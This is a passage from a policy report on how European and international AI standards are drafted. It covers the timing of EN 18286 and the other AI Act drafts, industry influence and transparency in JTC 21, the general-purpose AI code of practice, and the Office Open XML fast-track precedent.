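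The Commission took three months to cite EN 18286, compared with an average of about eight months in 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) mentions that ANEC, which represents European consumers, contributed from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements. The standard covers the provider's organisation and not the performance of its product, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that it "changes everything" is an exaggeration. Because of the citation, a company that follows the standard can be presumed to have a suitable quality management system, but it must still show, without a cited standard to rely on, that its data are good enough and its system is accurate.

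### The other drafts

Most of the ten subjects depend on drafts that JTC 21 had not finished. ETUC reported on the drafts' progress up to February 2026, and *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from the Luxembourg portal Portail Qualité, describes their status in July.

| Draft | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Finished by the working group in December 2025 and sent to the Commission; revised scope awaiting approval in February |
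| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Sent to the Commission in early 2026; split into three parts by July |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Due to go to the Commission around February; by July this number referred to the part on transparency |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent to the Commission for preview by November 2025; still in development in July |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Under revision in February; due to go to the Commission by 15 June |
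| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Under revision in February; due to go to the Commission by 15 June |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Still in development in July |

The dates for prEN 18284 imply that its Enquiry had not begun as of February 2026. JTC 21 is also working with SC 42 on a logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which may cover part of the AI Act's record-keeping requirement if the Commission approves it.

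Splitting prEN 18229-1 could help, because a dispute over human oversight no longer holds up the part on logging. It also gives national members more documents to read and creates more places where definitions can diverge. JTC 21 is preparing an overview of how all the standards fit together, partly so that companies can plan before the standards arrive, but the overview was unfinished in July.

The October measures did not obviously speed up the drafts that had already reached the Commission. The Commission had at least three by early 2026, but none had been published by 21 October. The measures shortened the drafting before the Commission's assessment and the voting after the Enquiry, but did not change the assessment. Working drafts are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a draft is waiting for the Commission, being rewritten or already out for Enquiry. The early assessment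 is still useful because it is meant to prevent late objections like those to EN 18031.

### Moving the legal dates

The EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Official Journal published the amendment on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later, less than a week before companies would otherwise have had to comply on 2 August.

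| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under existing EU safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation's preamble lists late standards as one of several reasons for the postponement. Common specifications and other guidance were also late, and governments had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements needed to enforce the rules. The preamble also cites the risk that keeping the original date would significantly increase costs.

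The new dates will not move if the standards are late again. This gives companies a date to plan for and puts pressure on JTC 21, but the EU would need another law to give companies more time.

Postponement weakens protection for people affected by these systems even after the duties begin. If a provider puts a type and model of system on the market before then, it can keep selling units without meeting the duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment program launched in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale for years without meeting them. The extra 16 months let more products qualify for this exemption and give providers a reason to launch before the deadline. But software changes often, so some providers will lose the exemption when an update significantly changes the design.

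The amendment also creates more work for standards bodies. The Commission is to request standards for companies that must meet both the AI Act and other product laws. These standards must build on ones the Commission has already cited, so the committees cannot complete them until the first set is ready.

### Is there enough time before December 2027?

EN 18286 took 349 days from the opening of its Enquiry to its citation. The history of that standard gives a rough idea of when other drafts must enter Enquiry if they are to be cited by 2 December 2027:

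| Route | Days from Enquiry to citation | Latest start of Enquiry |
|---|---|---|
| The same as EN 18286, with an eight-week Formal Vote | 349 | 18 December 2026 |
| The same, with the new four-week Formal Vote | 321 | 15 January 2027 |
| Positive Enquiry, a decision within six weeks and no Formal Vote | 251 | 26 March 2027 |

These dates assume that the Commission cites each standard as fast as it cited EN 18286. If it took the average time for 2026, all three dates would fall more than five months earlier, and even the fastest route would have had to start in mid-October 2026. The dates also leave companies no time to apply the standards. To give them six months, the committee would have needed to open every Enquiry by late September 2026, even with the quick citation.

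The request will expire on 28 February 2027. If the remaining standards are not finished by then, the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it, as it did in 2025.

### From an exception to a general rule

CEN and CENELEC called the October 2025 measures exceptional and temporary. They have since decided to make direct publication the normal route for all European standards from the first quarter of 2027. The reform applies to new projects and to existing drafts that reach the relevant stage after it begins, so it could cover JTC 21's unfinished standards.

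Under the general rule, a committee must consider each Enquiry comment before it can leave a correction for a later revision. The October measure, an exception to this rule, was less cautious because a positive vote was enough to postpone the comments as a group.

For a draft like EN 18286, the reform would save only the four weeks cut from the Formal Vote, because a committee that makes technical changes still needs that vote. It would save much more time on a mature text that attracts few objections. Most AI Act drafts are probably more like EN 18286, since they cover new subjects on which many national bodies will want changes.

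### Common specifications

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission may adopt common specifications, which are detailed technical requirements issued as a legal act, if the standards bodies miss their deadline and the Commission does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable time. A provider that follows the specifications receives a presumption of conformity, as with a cited standard.

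CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines, so the first of these conditions has been met since 2025. The Commission could still expect standards to arrive, which is a reason not to adopt common specifications. Common specifications might not be quick either. The Commission took 1.7 years on average just to prepare and adopt a request for standards, and it would also need to find specialists to write the technical text, many of whom are already working on JTC 21's drafts.

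The greatest difference is that national standards bodies can reject a European standard but have no vote on a common specification. Almost half the EEA's standards bodies may have voted against the first version of EN 18286, and the committee had to revise it before they would approve it. Removing the vote removes a source of delay, but also the pressure that led to 12 weeks of corrections. The threat of common specifications may be more useful than the specifications themselves, since a committee that expects the Commission to step in has a reason to settle its disputes. The Commission would then resemble the neutral party in Farrell and Simcoe's model, but it is only partly neutral because it wrote the AI Act and wants it to take effect.

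### Reforming the regulation on standards

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed to revise Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's rules on standardisation. The Commission wants to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). It would set clearer deadlines in its requests for standards and clarify when it may use common specifications.

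The 2025 deadline for the AI Act standards was clear, but nobody could have met it, so a clearer one would have helped little. A deadline is more likely to change how a committee works if it allows enough time for the procedure and missing it has consequences.

The proposal would also let companies use interim results to support their claims of conformity, which could make provisional documents more useful in Europe. If a partial standard on risk management had some legal value, companies could start using it while JTC 21 argued over the rest. The benefit would depend on how much legal value interim documents have and how thoroughly the Commission checks them. A weak interim text with full legal effect would have the same problem as EN 18031's password option.

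Another change would allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the official European bodies, under certain conditions, and let other standards organisations contribute. This could save drafting time where a good text already exists, but it would also make forum shopping easier, so the conditions matter as much as the time saved.

The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body that represents employers, workers and civil society, has recommended assessing standardisation requests before the Commission issues them. Its *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* also calls for funding and easier access so that small firms, trade unions and civil society can take part. Assessing requests early would lengthen the first phase, but it might have prevented the Commission from basing its request for AI standards on an unfinished law and allowing 23 months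 to write them.

The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the reform. Even if they move quickly, it will probably come too late to help with the standards that companies need by December 2027.

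## Who writes the European AI rules: influence and openness

JTC 21 blamed its delays partly on the need for agreement among many interests. Outsiders cannot easily tell whose interests these are, because CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names or employers of the experts who draft their standards. While JTC 21 was still at work, the Commission had a code of practice for general-purpose AI models written in nine months. Critics accused large technology companies of having too much influence over both the standards and the code.

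### Two counts of the same committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, tried to work out JTC 21's membership from public traces. It searched online, particularly on LinkedIn, for people who said they took part, and interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 participants:

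| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The first two groups together make up 55 per cent. The method misses anyone who doesn't mention the committee online, and consultants have a commercial reason to mention it. The Commission could see a list of more than 200 registered experts, so the method also missed at least 58 people. But the Commission did not dispute the overall picture at the time. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry was still the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards.

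A year later the European Commission gave a different account, saying that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It based this on a questionnaire sent to the experts in March 2025 by the committee's task group on inclusiveness, which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads. Reportedly, 146 of 195 eligible participants answered. If just over half of those who answered came from outside industry and everyone who didn't answer worked in it, the true share from outside industry would be 38 per cent.

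The two counts may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. If the Observatory had classed its 24 consultants as independents, 62 per cent of its sample would have come from outside industry, instead of 45 per cent. Outsiders can't check how the questionnaire classified consultants, because the results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform. Consultants also don't have to say publicly who pays them.

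Head counts are also a poor measure of each person's influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in every working group. But the Observatory found four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM, while most European companies had one representative. A multinational can join the national standards body in each country where it has a branch, and meetings identify experts only by name and country. One expert told the Observatory of people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and, it turned out, "all have the same line manager". A chair looking for consensus could easily count their opinions as independent.

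### How long processes and short deadlines favour large firms

Someone who gives a committee one day a week for three years spends about 140 working days on it. A company with four experts can divide the meetings among them, but a university lecturer or a small charity has to fit them around other work. Gornet (2025) interviewed JTC 21 experts for *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and money and were often frustrated.

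The EU pays for some of this participation. On average, ANEC receives €1.37 million a year, ETUC €366,000, the environmental group ECOS €833,000 and Small Business Standards €1.65 million. These sums cover all their work on standards, not only AI. In its evaluation, the Commission still listed the length of the process and the cost of taking part among these groups' main difficulties.

A shorter process would cost these groups less, but speed also helps large firms. Drafting often starts with a blank page and a call for contributions, according to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it at once, and the closer the standard comes to that policy, the less the company has to change. A shorter deadline makes it harder for anyone else to write an alternative.

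Small drafting groups have a similar effect. The October 2025 measures called for a few experts who were already active to finish the most delayed drafts. These were most likely to be people who could afford to attend regularly for two years, although the group could also have included consumer or union experts.

Influence may lead to vague standards more than to clauses that favour one company. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told the Observatory that many participants preferred best practice to enforceable requirements, and that global companies wanted European standards to stay close to international ones. Gornet found that standards bodies avoided hard choices about values by keeping their texts general, and concluded that the standards risked largely repeating existing principles and laws. Vague standards benefit companies that want weak rules, but a committee that cannot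 agree on what fairness means would produce them even without lobbying.

The Commission has resisted some of this pressure. In February 2025 about a dozen of its officials reviewed all the drafts, and one of their main criticisms was about the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act. The international standard deals with risks to the organisation, while the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights.

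### Two rulings on the status of standards

If a private committee's text has legal force, the public has a stronger claim to know who wrote it. Two EU Court of Justice rulings are relevant to that claim.

The first, in 2016, arose from a building dispute in Ireland. James Elliott Construction had used crushed rock from Irish Asphalt under a youth centre in Dublin, and the floors and ceilings cracked because the rock contained pyrite, a mineral that swells. The contract referred to the Irish version of a harmonised standard for such material, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard. The Court said it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. It added that this was acceptable only because the Commission requests such standards, monitors the work closely and checks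 the result.

The second ruling concerned access to standards. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court decided that an overriding public interest required disclosure, since people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

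National standards bodies sell standards, and the income helps pay for standards work. Cheaper access helps researchers and small firms find faults. The price of the Wi-Fi standard, for example, was one obstacle to outside scrutiny of its WEP encryption. But bodies that lose sales might raise their membership fees, which would make it harder for small groups to join the drafting. Public funding could keep both prices and fees low, at taxpayers' expense.

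The ruling covers finished standards whose references the Commission has published, which have included EN 18286 since 14 October 2026. The ruling did not settle whether the public may see the standard's drafts, the minutes or the names of the people who wrote it.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of one working group. The Commission replied that it did not hold these documents. Five staff members of its AI Office have access to CEN and CENELEC's platform, where they can read minutes, but the Commission distinguished this access from holding the documents.

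In July 2025 the Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, which require it to publish agendas and minutes. It also wanted experts' employers made public, consultants to name their clients, and the Commission to ensure a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened inquiry 1974/2025/MIK that September. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for the standards' content or for how CEN and CENELEC produced them, which she found hard to reconcile with the Court's rulings.

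The Commission replied in February 2026 that it monitors the work before, during and after drafting. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and its own staff, rather than the outside consultants it often uses, would assess the finished standards. It rejected applying the expert-group rules to JTC 21 because they bar people with conflicts of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI systems, along with their expertise.

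That argument is a good reason not to ban conflicts of interest, but a much weaker reason not to disclose them. The IETF's participants work for browser makers and network companies, and anyone can read what they write on its mailing lists. The Commission also objected that draft standards are not yet law, that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, and that their business model might suffer. Publishing a list of employers would hardly reduce sales of a standard. The Commission had earlier cited data protection, but CEN and CENELEC could publish the number of experts from each company without naming anyone.

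In April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted that the Court had taken no position on access to minutes and lists of participants, so the law on this was unsettled.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it had to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions. She announced this request on 27 November, six weeks after the Commission had cited EN 18286. Her suggestions are not binding,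 and the remaining drafts may be finished before the suggestions have much effect.

### A code written in nine months

Karen Yeung and a co-author, Shaw, argue that the Commission, rather than the standards committees, should oversee politically contested digital standards as common specifications, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The code of practice is the closest existing test of this idea, although it is voluntary and the Commission did not write it.

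The code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most capable models. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. About a thousand people and organisations took part from the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. They could comment on the text, but the chairs decided its content.

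| | JTC 21's first cited standard | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Request in May 2023 | September 2024 |
| Finish | Citation in October 2026 | Publication in July 2025 |
| Time taken | 41 months | Just over nine months |
| Who decides on the text | Experts by consensus, then national bodies by vote | Independent chairs |
| Who can read early drafts | Committee participants | Everyone |
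| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity | A way to demonstrate compliance, without the presumption |

The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Participants had about two weeks to comment on the first, less than four weeks on the second (over Christmas) and less than three on the third. Even so, the final code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after its legal deadline of 2 May and three weeks before the developers' duties began.

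Civil society groups particularly criticized a change in how the drafts treated large-scale illegal discrimination. Earlier drafts listed it among the risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess, but the third draft moved it to a list of risks for them to consider. The final code names four risks that these developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over which to pursue.

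The change suited developers, but there was also a legal argument for it. The AI Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the most capable models, and much simpler software can also discriminate. Because the chairs published the drafts, outsiders could at least see the change and object before the text was final.

Critics also objected to the process. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants relied on larger meetings and written comments. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argued that large companies had used this access to weaken the rules. Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups had also complained that the consultancies the Commission hired to help with the process had commercial interests in the AI market. The chairs had a practical reason to meet developers separately, since only developers could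 say whether a test was feasible on their models. But a similar need for information from an interested party led NIST to rely on the NSA over Dual EC.

### Signatures and enforcement

Developers also had influence because they could refuse to sign the code. If no major company had signed, the Commission would have been embarrassed, so the chairs had reason to keep the code acceptable to developers.

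Most of the large Western developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. Meta refused in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission's first list, that August, had about 25 signatories, none of them major Chinese developers. Meta's refusal is evidence against the strongest version of the critics' claim, because a company that had controlled the text would have had little reason to reject it. The companies that signed may still have obtained the changes they wanted.

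Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can now demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. It had said that it would focus on whether signatories followed the code, and that it might request more information from companies that had not signed. The code therefore affects how the Commission supervises a developer even without a presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard or common specifications could add that presumption, but the Commission had not requested a standard for these models by October 2026.

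The Commission is still clarifying the code. On 28 October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on Commitment 8, which requires developers to decide who within the company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The report concentrates on the measure that the Commission considers most in need of clarification, which divides the work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and supplies a detailed checklist. The report adds some of the detail that the chairs did not settle in nine months, but it came 15 months after the code and did not go through three public drafts as the code did.

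### Speed and influence

Large companies had an advantage both in JTC 21 and in drafting the code. In JTC 21 it came mainly from staff and money, which matter more the longer a committee works. In the code it came from access to the chairs, having experts ready during short comment periods, and the option of not signing. Shortening JTC 21's procedure would therefore probably change how large companies exert influence more than how much influence they have.

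Most of the limits on that influence came from outside the drafting groups. National bodies voted down EN 18286 after its working group had approved it unanimously, and the Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission also fixed JTC 21's ten subjects in its request, so the committee could not drop the standard on bias, whereas the code's chairs could move discrimination to another list. These differences come from who set the agenda and who had the last word, not from speed. The two texts also cover different products, and two cases can't show how much the timetable mattered.

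Judging whether either text was captured is harder, because outsiders cannot check whether every objection received a technical answer. JTC 21 records its answers to comments but keeps them confidential. The code's drafts are public, but its chairs did not have to answer every comment individually.

Publishing the names of experts' employers and consultants' clients would make capture easier to spot and take almost no extra time. The Commission's October 2026 proposal to reform the EU's standardisation rules is meant to increase the representation of smaller companies, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). This would give small firms more say in the drafting, but unless consultants have to name their clients, they could still speak for a large company without saying so.

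## ISO/IEC: international AI standards and the fast-track procedure

Critics of JTC 21 worry that one company can speak through several national delegations. In 2007 and 2008 critics made a similar complaint about Microsoft, which wanted ISO and IEC to adopt its Office file format as an international standard. The proposal went through JTC 1, the joint ISO/IEC committee for information technology, whose subcommittee SC 42 now writes the international AI standards. JTC 1 had a fast-track procedure that let an outside text skip the early stages.

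### Entering at the enquiry

The format, Office Open XML, is used for files that end in .docx or .xlsx. It specifies how a file stores text, tables and formulas, so that other companies' programs can open it. Microsoft first took it to Ecma International, an industry association. Ecma's committee, which included Apple, Intel and the British Library, worked on it for a year, and the text grew to about 6,000 pages.

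Ecma's status in JTC 1 entitled it to submit its own standards, and it submitted Office Open XML on 20 December 2006. JTC 1 treated the text as an enquiry draft, so it skipped the proposal ballot, working draft and committee stage. National bodies first had 30 days to report contradictions with existing standards, and 20 replied, according to a memo by the chief executives of ISO and IEC reproduced in Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008). ISO and IEC already had a standard for office documents, the OpenDocument Format, which IBM and Sun Microsystems supported. The officials in charge decided that national bodies should settle the objections by voting.

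The vote lasted five months, until September 2007, compared with 12 weeks today. Reading the whole text in that time still meant reading about 40 pages a day. Google (2007), a competitor of Microsoft, complained that this was too little time for a specification of that size.

### A failed ballot and a five-day meeting

The draft failed on both criteria, though it missed the second by a single vote:

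| | Required | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-members' votes in favour | At least 66.7% | 53% | 75% |
| All votes against | At most 25% | 26% | 14% |

The national bodies also sent 3,500 comments. Removing duplicates left just over 1,000 issues (ISO, 2008). Members had about six weeks to read Ecma's proposed answers, which filled about 1,600 pages. Under JTC 1's rules at the time, a meeting could revise a failed draft, and national bodies then had 30 days to change their votes.

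The meeting took place in Geneva in February 2008 and lasted five days. At eight hours a day, that allowed a little over two minutes per issue. Delegates discussed the issues that national bodies had marked as priorities, then voted on the remaining answers without discussion. They had approved this method by 29 votes to none, with two abstentions. According to South Africa's delegation, 67 of the 1,027 answers were discussed.

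By the end of March, enough countries had changed their votes for the draft to pass. When they did so, they had the original text and a list of agreed changes, but not the finished standard. In their memo, the chief executives called complaints about this "correct but irrelevant", because the rules did not require a final text at that point.

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 29500 in November 2008, 23 months after Ecma submitted it. An ordinary ISO/IEC standard typically takes 24 to 36 months, so the fast track saved little time. Much of the checking that the procedure left out happened later, through comments that delegates had to deal with in a week.

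### New members and lost ballots

SC 34, the JTC 1 subcommittee for document formats, grew from 23 members at the end of 2006 to 48 within a year, according to *P Country Upgrades Continue*. *OOXML loses a battle* (Edge, 2007) mentions allegations that eleven countries changed their voting status at the last minute.

In Sweden, a Microsoft employee offered business partners "marketing contributions" if they joined the national committee and voted in favour. Microsoft said the employee had broken company policy and that it had withdrawn the offer. The Swedish institute cancelled its vote because one company had voted more than once. Norway's committee grew from six or seven members to 30. Most of them wanted to keep Norway's vote against the format, but the Norwegian institute's management changed it to a vote in favour.

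Microsoft's opponents organised too. IBM, which backed the rival format, campaigned against the draft, and many of the Norwegian objectors came from the open-source software movement. In Britain, the High Court found no arguable breach of procedure in BSI's decision to vote in favour. The arrival of new members therefore shows that a committee's balance can change quickly before a valuable decision, but it doesn't prove that Microsoft controlled the result.

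The influx also held up other standards. Martin Bryan, who led one of SC 34's working groups, complained in his *Report on WG1 activity for December 2007 Meeting* (2007) that about two-thirds of the new members ignored their duty to vote. A ballot counted only if at least half of the P-members took part, so the group had to repeat ballots on standards that should already have passed. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34's *Summary of Voting on JTC 1/SC 34 N 870* (2007) records that one ballot in September 2007, on cooperation with an outside group, failed automatically for this reason. Others pointed out that long-standing members also missed votes, but according to *Name’n and Shame’n Where the Credit is Due*, about 90 per cent of earlier ballots had reached the required turnout.

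Bryan suggested that his successor move the group's unfinished work to OASIS, the consortium that had written the OpenDocument Format, and bring it back to ISO by a faster route, which would have been forum shopping by a standards committee itself.

### Appeals and changes to the rules

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the format's approval. South Africa argued that outside organisations were using JTC 1 to avoid building consensus, and that large multinationals could influence many national bodies at once. Venezuela objected that members had far too much to analyse in the time available. The chief executives replied that national bodies had answered this point through their votes. The ISO and IEC management boards rejected all four appeals in August 2008. Microsoft stressed that 61 countries had voted to approve the format (ADTmag, 2008).

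That November a JTC 1 working group on procedures recommended changes, including an explanatory report with every fast-track submission, a ban on using the route for amendments, and a single committee meeting to deal with all comments. Andy Updegrove, a lawyer whose firm represented OASIS, wrote in *13 Ways of Looking at a Flawed Process* that a single meeting would guarantee shallow reviews of very long texts. Alex Brown, who had chaired the Geneva meeting and defended its conduct, replied that he would like large texts barred from accelerated routes altogether.

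ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2024* (2024) contains the explanatory report and the ban on amendments. A text still entered at the enquiry stage, but if it failed the enquiry, its fast track ended and the committee had to decide what to do next. Under this rule, Office Open XML would have stopped in September 2007, when it failed its enquiry. Members could get a final vote on the finished text, although JTC 1's leaders could skip it. According to ISO (2026), a new Adoption Process replaced JTC 1's fast track on 5 October 2026.

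### A standard its sponsor did not fully follow

The Geneva meeting improved the text. National bodies moved the features they disliked into a variant called Transitional, meant only for converting old documents, and kept a cleaner variant called Strict for new ones. Brown believed the standard passed because of this compromise.

Two years later Brown wrote in *Microsoft Fails the Standards Test* (2010) that the pre-release version of Office 2010 still created new documents in an extended form of Transitional. Its files failed checks by simple programs that he and a Danish expert, Jesper Lund Stocholm, had written, largely because the standard contradicted itself. Brown estimated that 95 per cent of the work of correcting the standard remained. Stocholm thought that Microsoft had had too little time to support Strict in that release. Office 2013 added Strict as an option, but Transitional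 remained the default.

Hundreds of millions of people use the format, but they would have used it even without ISO because Office dominated the market. The standard's defects are better evidence of the harm done by the short review. A committee with more time would probably have removed many contradictions, though it could not have made Microsoft use the Strict variant.

JTC 1 can also adopt outside texts on AI, and many exist. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) refers to a dataset of more than 1,400 AI-related standards. Most would be much shorter than 6,000 pages and so easier to review at a late stage.

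### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's best-known standard, in December 2023 after about three years of work, without using the fast-track procedure. It describes a management system for any organisation that develops or uses AI.

The maker of software that ranks job applicants would have to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks, and consider how the software could affect applicants and society. It would also have to audit itself regularly and fix any problems it found. An annex lists 38 controls, such as documenting where training data came from, and the company may leave one out if it gives a reason.

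The standard leaves the company to decide how much risk is acceptable. It sets no maximum error rate and no limit on differences between groups of applicants. As with UL 4600, two companies can therefore both follow the standard even if one's software makes far more mistakes than the other's.

ISO/IEC 42001 lets companies decide which harms matter because it has to work in countries with very different laws. The AI Act specifies those harms for providers, so JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 rather than rely on the international standard.

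Companies can ask an independent certification body to audit them against ISO/IEC 42001. Amazon Web Services announced its certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. ISO and IEC published their requirements for the auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, only in July 2025, so certification bodies issued the first certificates before they had a common standard for doing so. These announcements show that large developers find the certificate useful, but not how many smaller companies have one.

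### Keeping up with new models

SC 42 is also working on more specific subjects. Its testing series, ISO/IEC 42119, includes work on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and on judging the quality of text that a model writes from a prompt. The ISO/IEC 42105 project covers human oversight, and ISO/IEC 24970 is the logging standard that SC 42 shares with JTC 21.

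The October 2025 measures to speed up JTC 21 have hurt the joint work with Europe. In a commentary for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, Peter Brown reported that SC 42 had paused parallel development, in which the two committees work on the same text. National bodies still voted on every draft, so Brown's claim that Europe had abandoned consensus is too strong. But the pause shows that a shortcut in one organisation can slow work in another that relies on its procedures.

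The pace of AI development is a greater problem. Suppose SC 42 had registered a project on language models on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under today's 36-month limit, it would have had until the end of November 2025 to reach a final vote. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1 (its first reasoning model) and GPT-5. The rules also allow the committee up to 24 months of preliminary work before the proposal, so an idea can take five years to reach a final vote.

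The time limit may also be hard to meet for a series such as ISO/IEC 42119. Bryan wrote in 2007 that ISO's limits made sense for a single standard but were impossible for a small group writing several connected parts.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) found that standards bodies had concentrated on AI in general and done little on the safety of the most capable models. It also criticised ISO and IEC for typically revising standards only every five years. From May 2027, committees will instead set a "stability date" for reviewing each document. SC 42 could then set early dates for standards on fast-moving subjects, but it would still need experts with time to revise them.

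### Process standards and test standards

Standards that describe a process tend to go out of date slowly. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess risks and correct mistakes, which is as sensible for GPT-5 as it was for the models of 2023. But because the standard covers a company's process, a certificate gives a buyer little information about any particular model.

Test standards can show more about how well a system performs. An early example from SC 42 is ISO/IEC TS 4213, a Technical Specification published in October 2022, which covers how to measure how well a system sorts items into classes. For example, if 200 of 1,000 job applications come from suitable candidates, screening software might select 180 applications, of which 150 are from suitable candidates. The software is right about 920 applications, so its accuracy is 92 per cent, but it has missed 50 of the 200 suitable candidates,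 or 25 per cent. If companies report both figures in a standard way, buyers can compare their products.

Within weeks of TS 4213's publication, ChatGPT drew attention to systems that the method does not fit. A chatbot does not choose its answer from a fixed list of classes, and two good answers may share hardly any words. The arithmetic is still correct, but it covers a smaller share of the AI that people use. Tests for language models can also become less reliable over time, because developers may train a model on the published questions, deliberately or by accident.

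This contrast has exceptions. AES specifies every step of a cipher and has lasted 25 years, because the cipher doesn't change. A test standard can also age more slowly if it fixes the method, such as how to choose new questions and how many graders to use, but leaves out the questions. Its results are then harder to compare between laboratories. The car industry faces the same choice with ISO/PAS 8800, which leaves much of the evidence for an AI system's safety to the manufacturer.

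Fort argues that different groups of countries should write different kinds of standard. Her proposal relies on AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that study and test AI models:

| Group | Ability to react quickly | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, such as the US, UK, Japan and the EU | High | Low | High |
| The US and China, possibly with those signatories | Medium | Medium | High |
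| A broad membership like SC 42's | Low | High | Low |

She would give safety thresholds to the first group, incident response plans to the second, and shared methods that benefit from wide participation to the third. The ratings are her own judgements. A drawback of the proposal is that countries outside a small group would have no vote on the group's thresholds but might have to meet them to sell their products. South Africa objected to something similar in 2008.

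### Using AI to write standards

AI may speed up the drafting itself. In June 2026 ISO and IEC released the second version of their guidance for committees, according to ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026). The guidance permits experts to use AI and describes acceptable uses of tools that individuals choose, tools licensed by a national member, and tools licensed by ISO and IEC. Accountability is one of its principles, so experts presumably remain responsible for any text they submit.

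Confidentiality is the main restriction. In earlier guidance, IEC (2025) told experts not to put its copyrighted works, personal data or confidential information into free, public or unlicensed AI tools. Working drafts are confidential, so an expert following that rule could not paste one into a public chatbot.

AI could help small organisations most. A charity that cannot spare an expert for a week could use AI to draft an alternative clause in an afternoon, which would weaken the advantage of companies that arrive with a finished policy. AI tools could also look for contradictions like the ones Brown's simple programs found in Office Open XML. AI is less likely to shorten disputes in which each side understands the other's proposal and still prefers its own.

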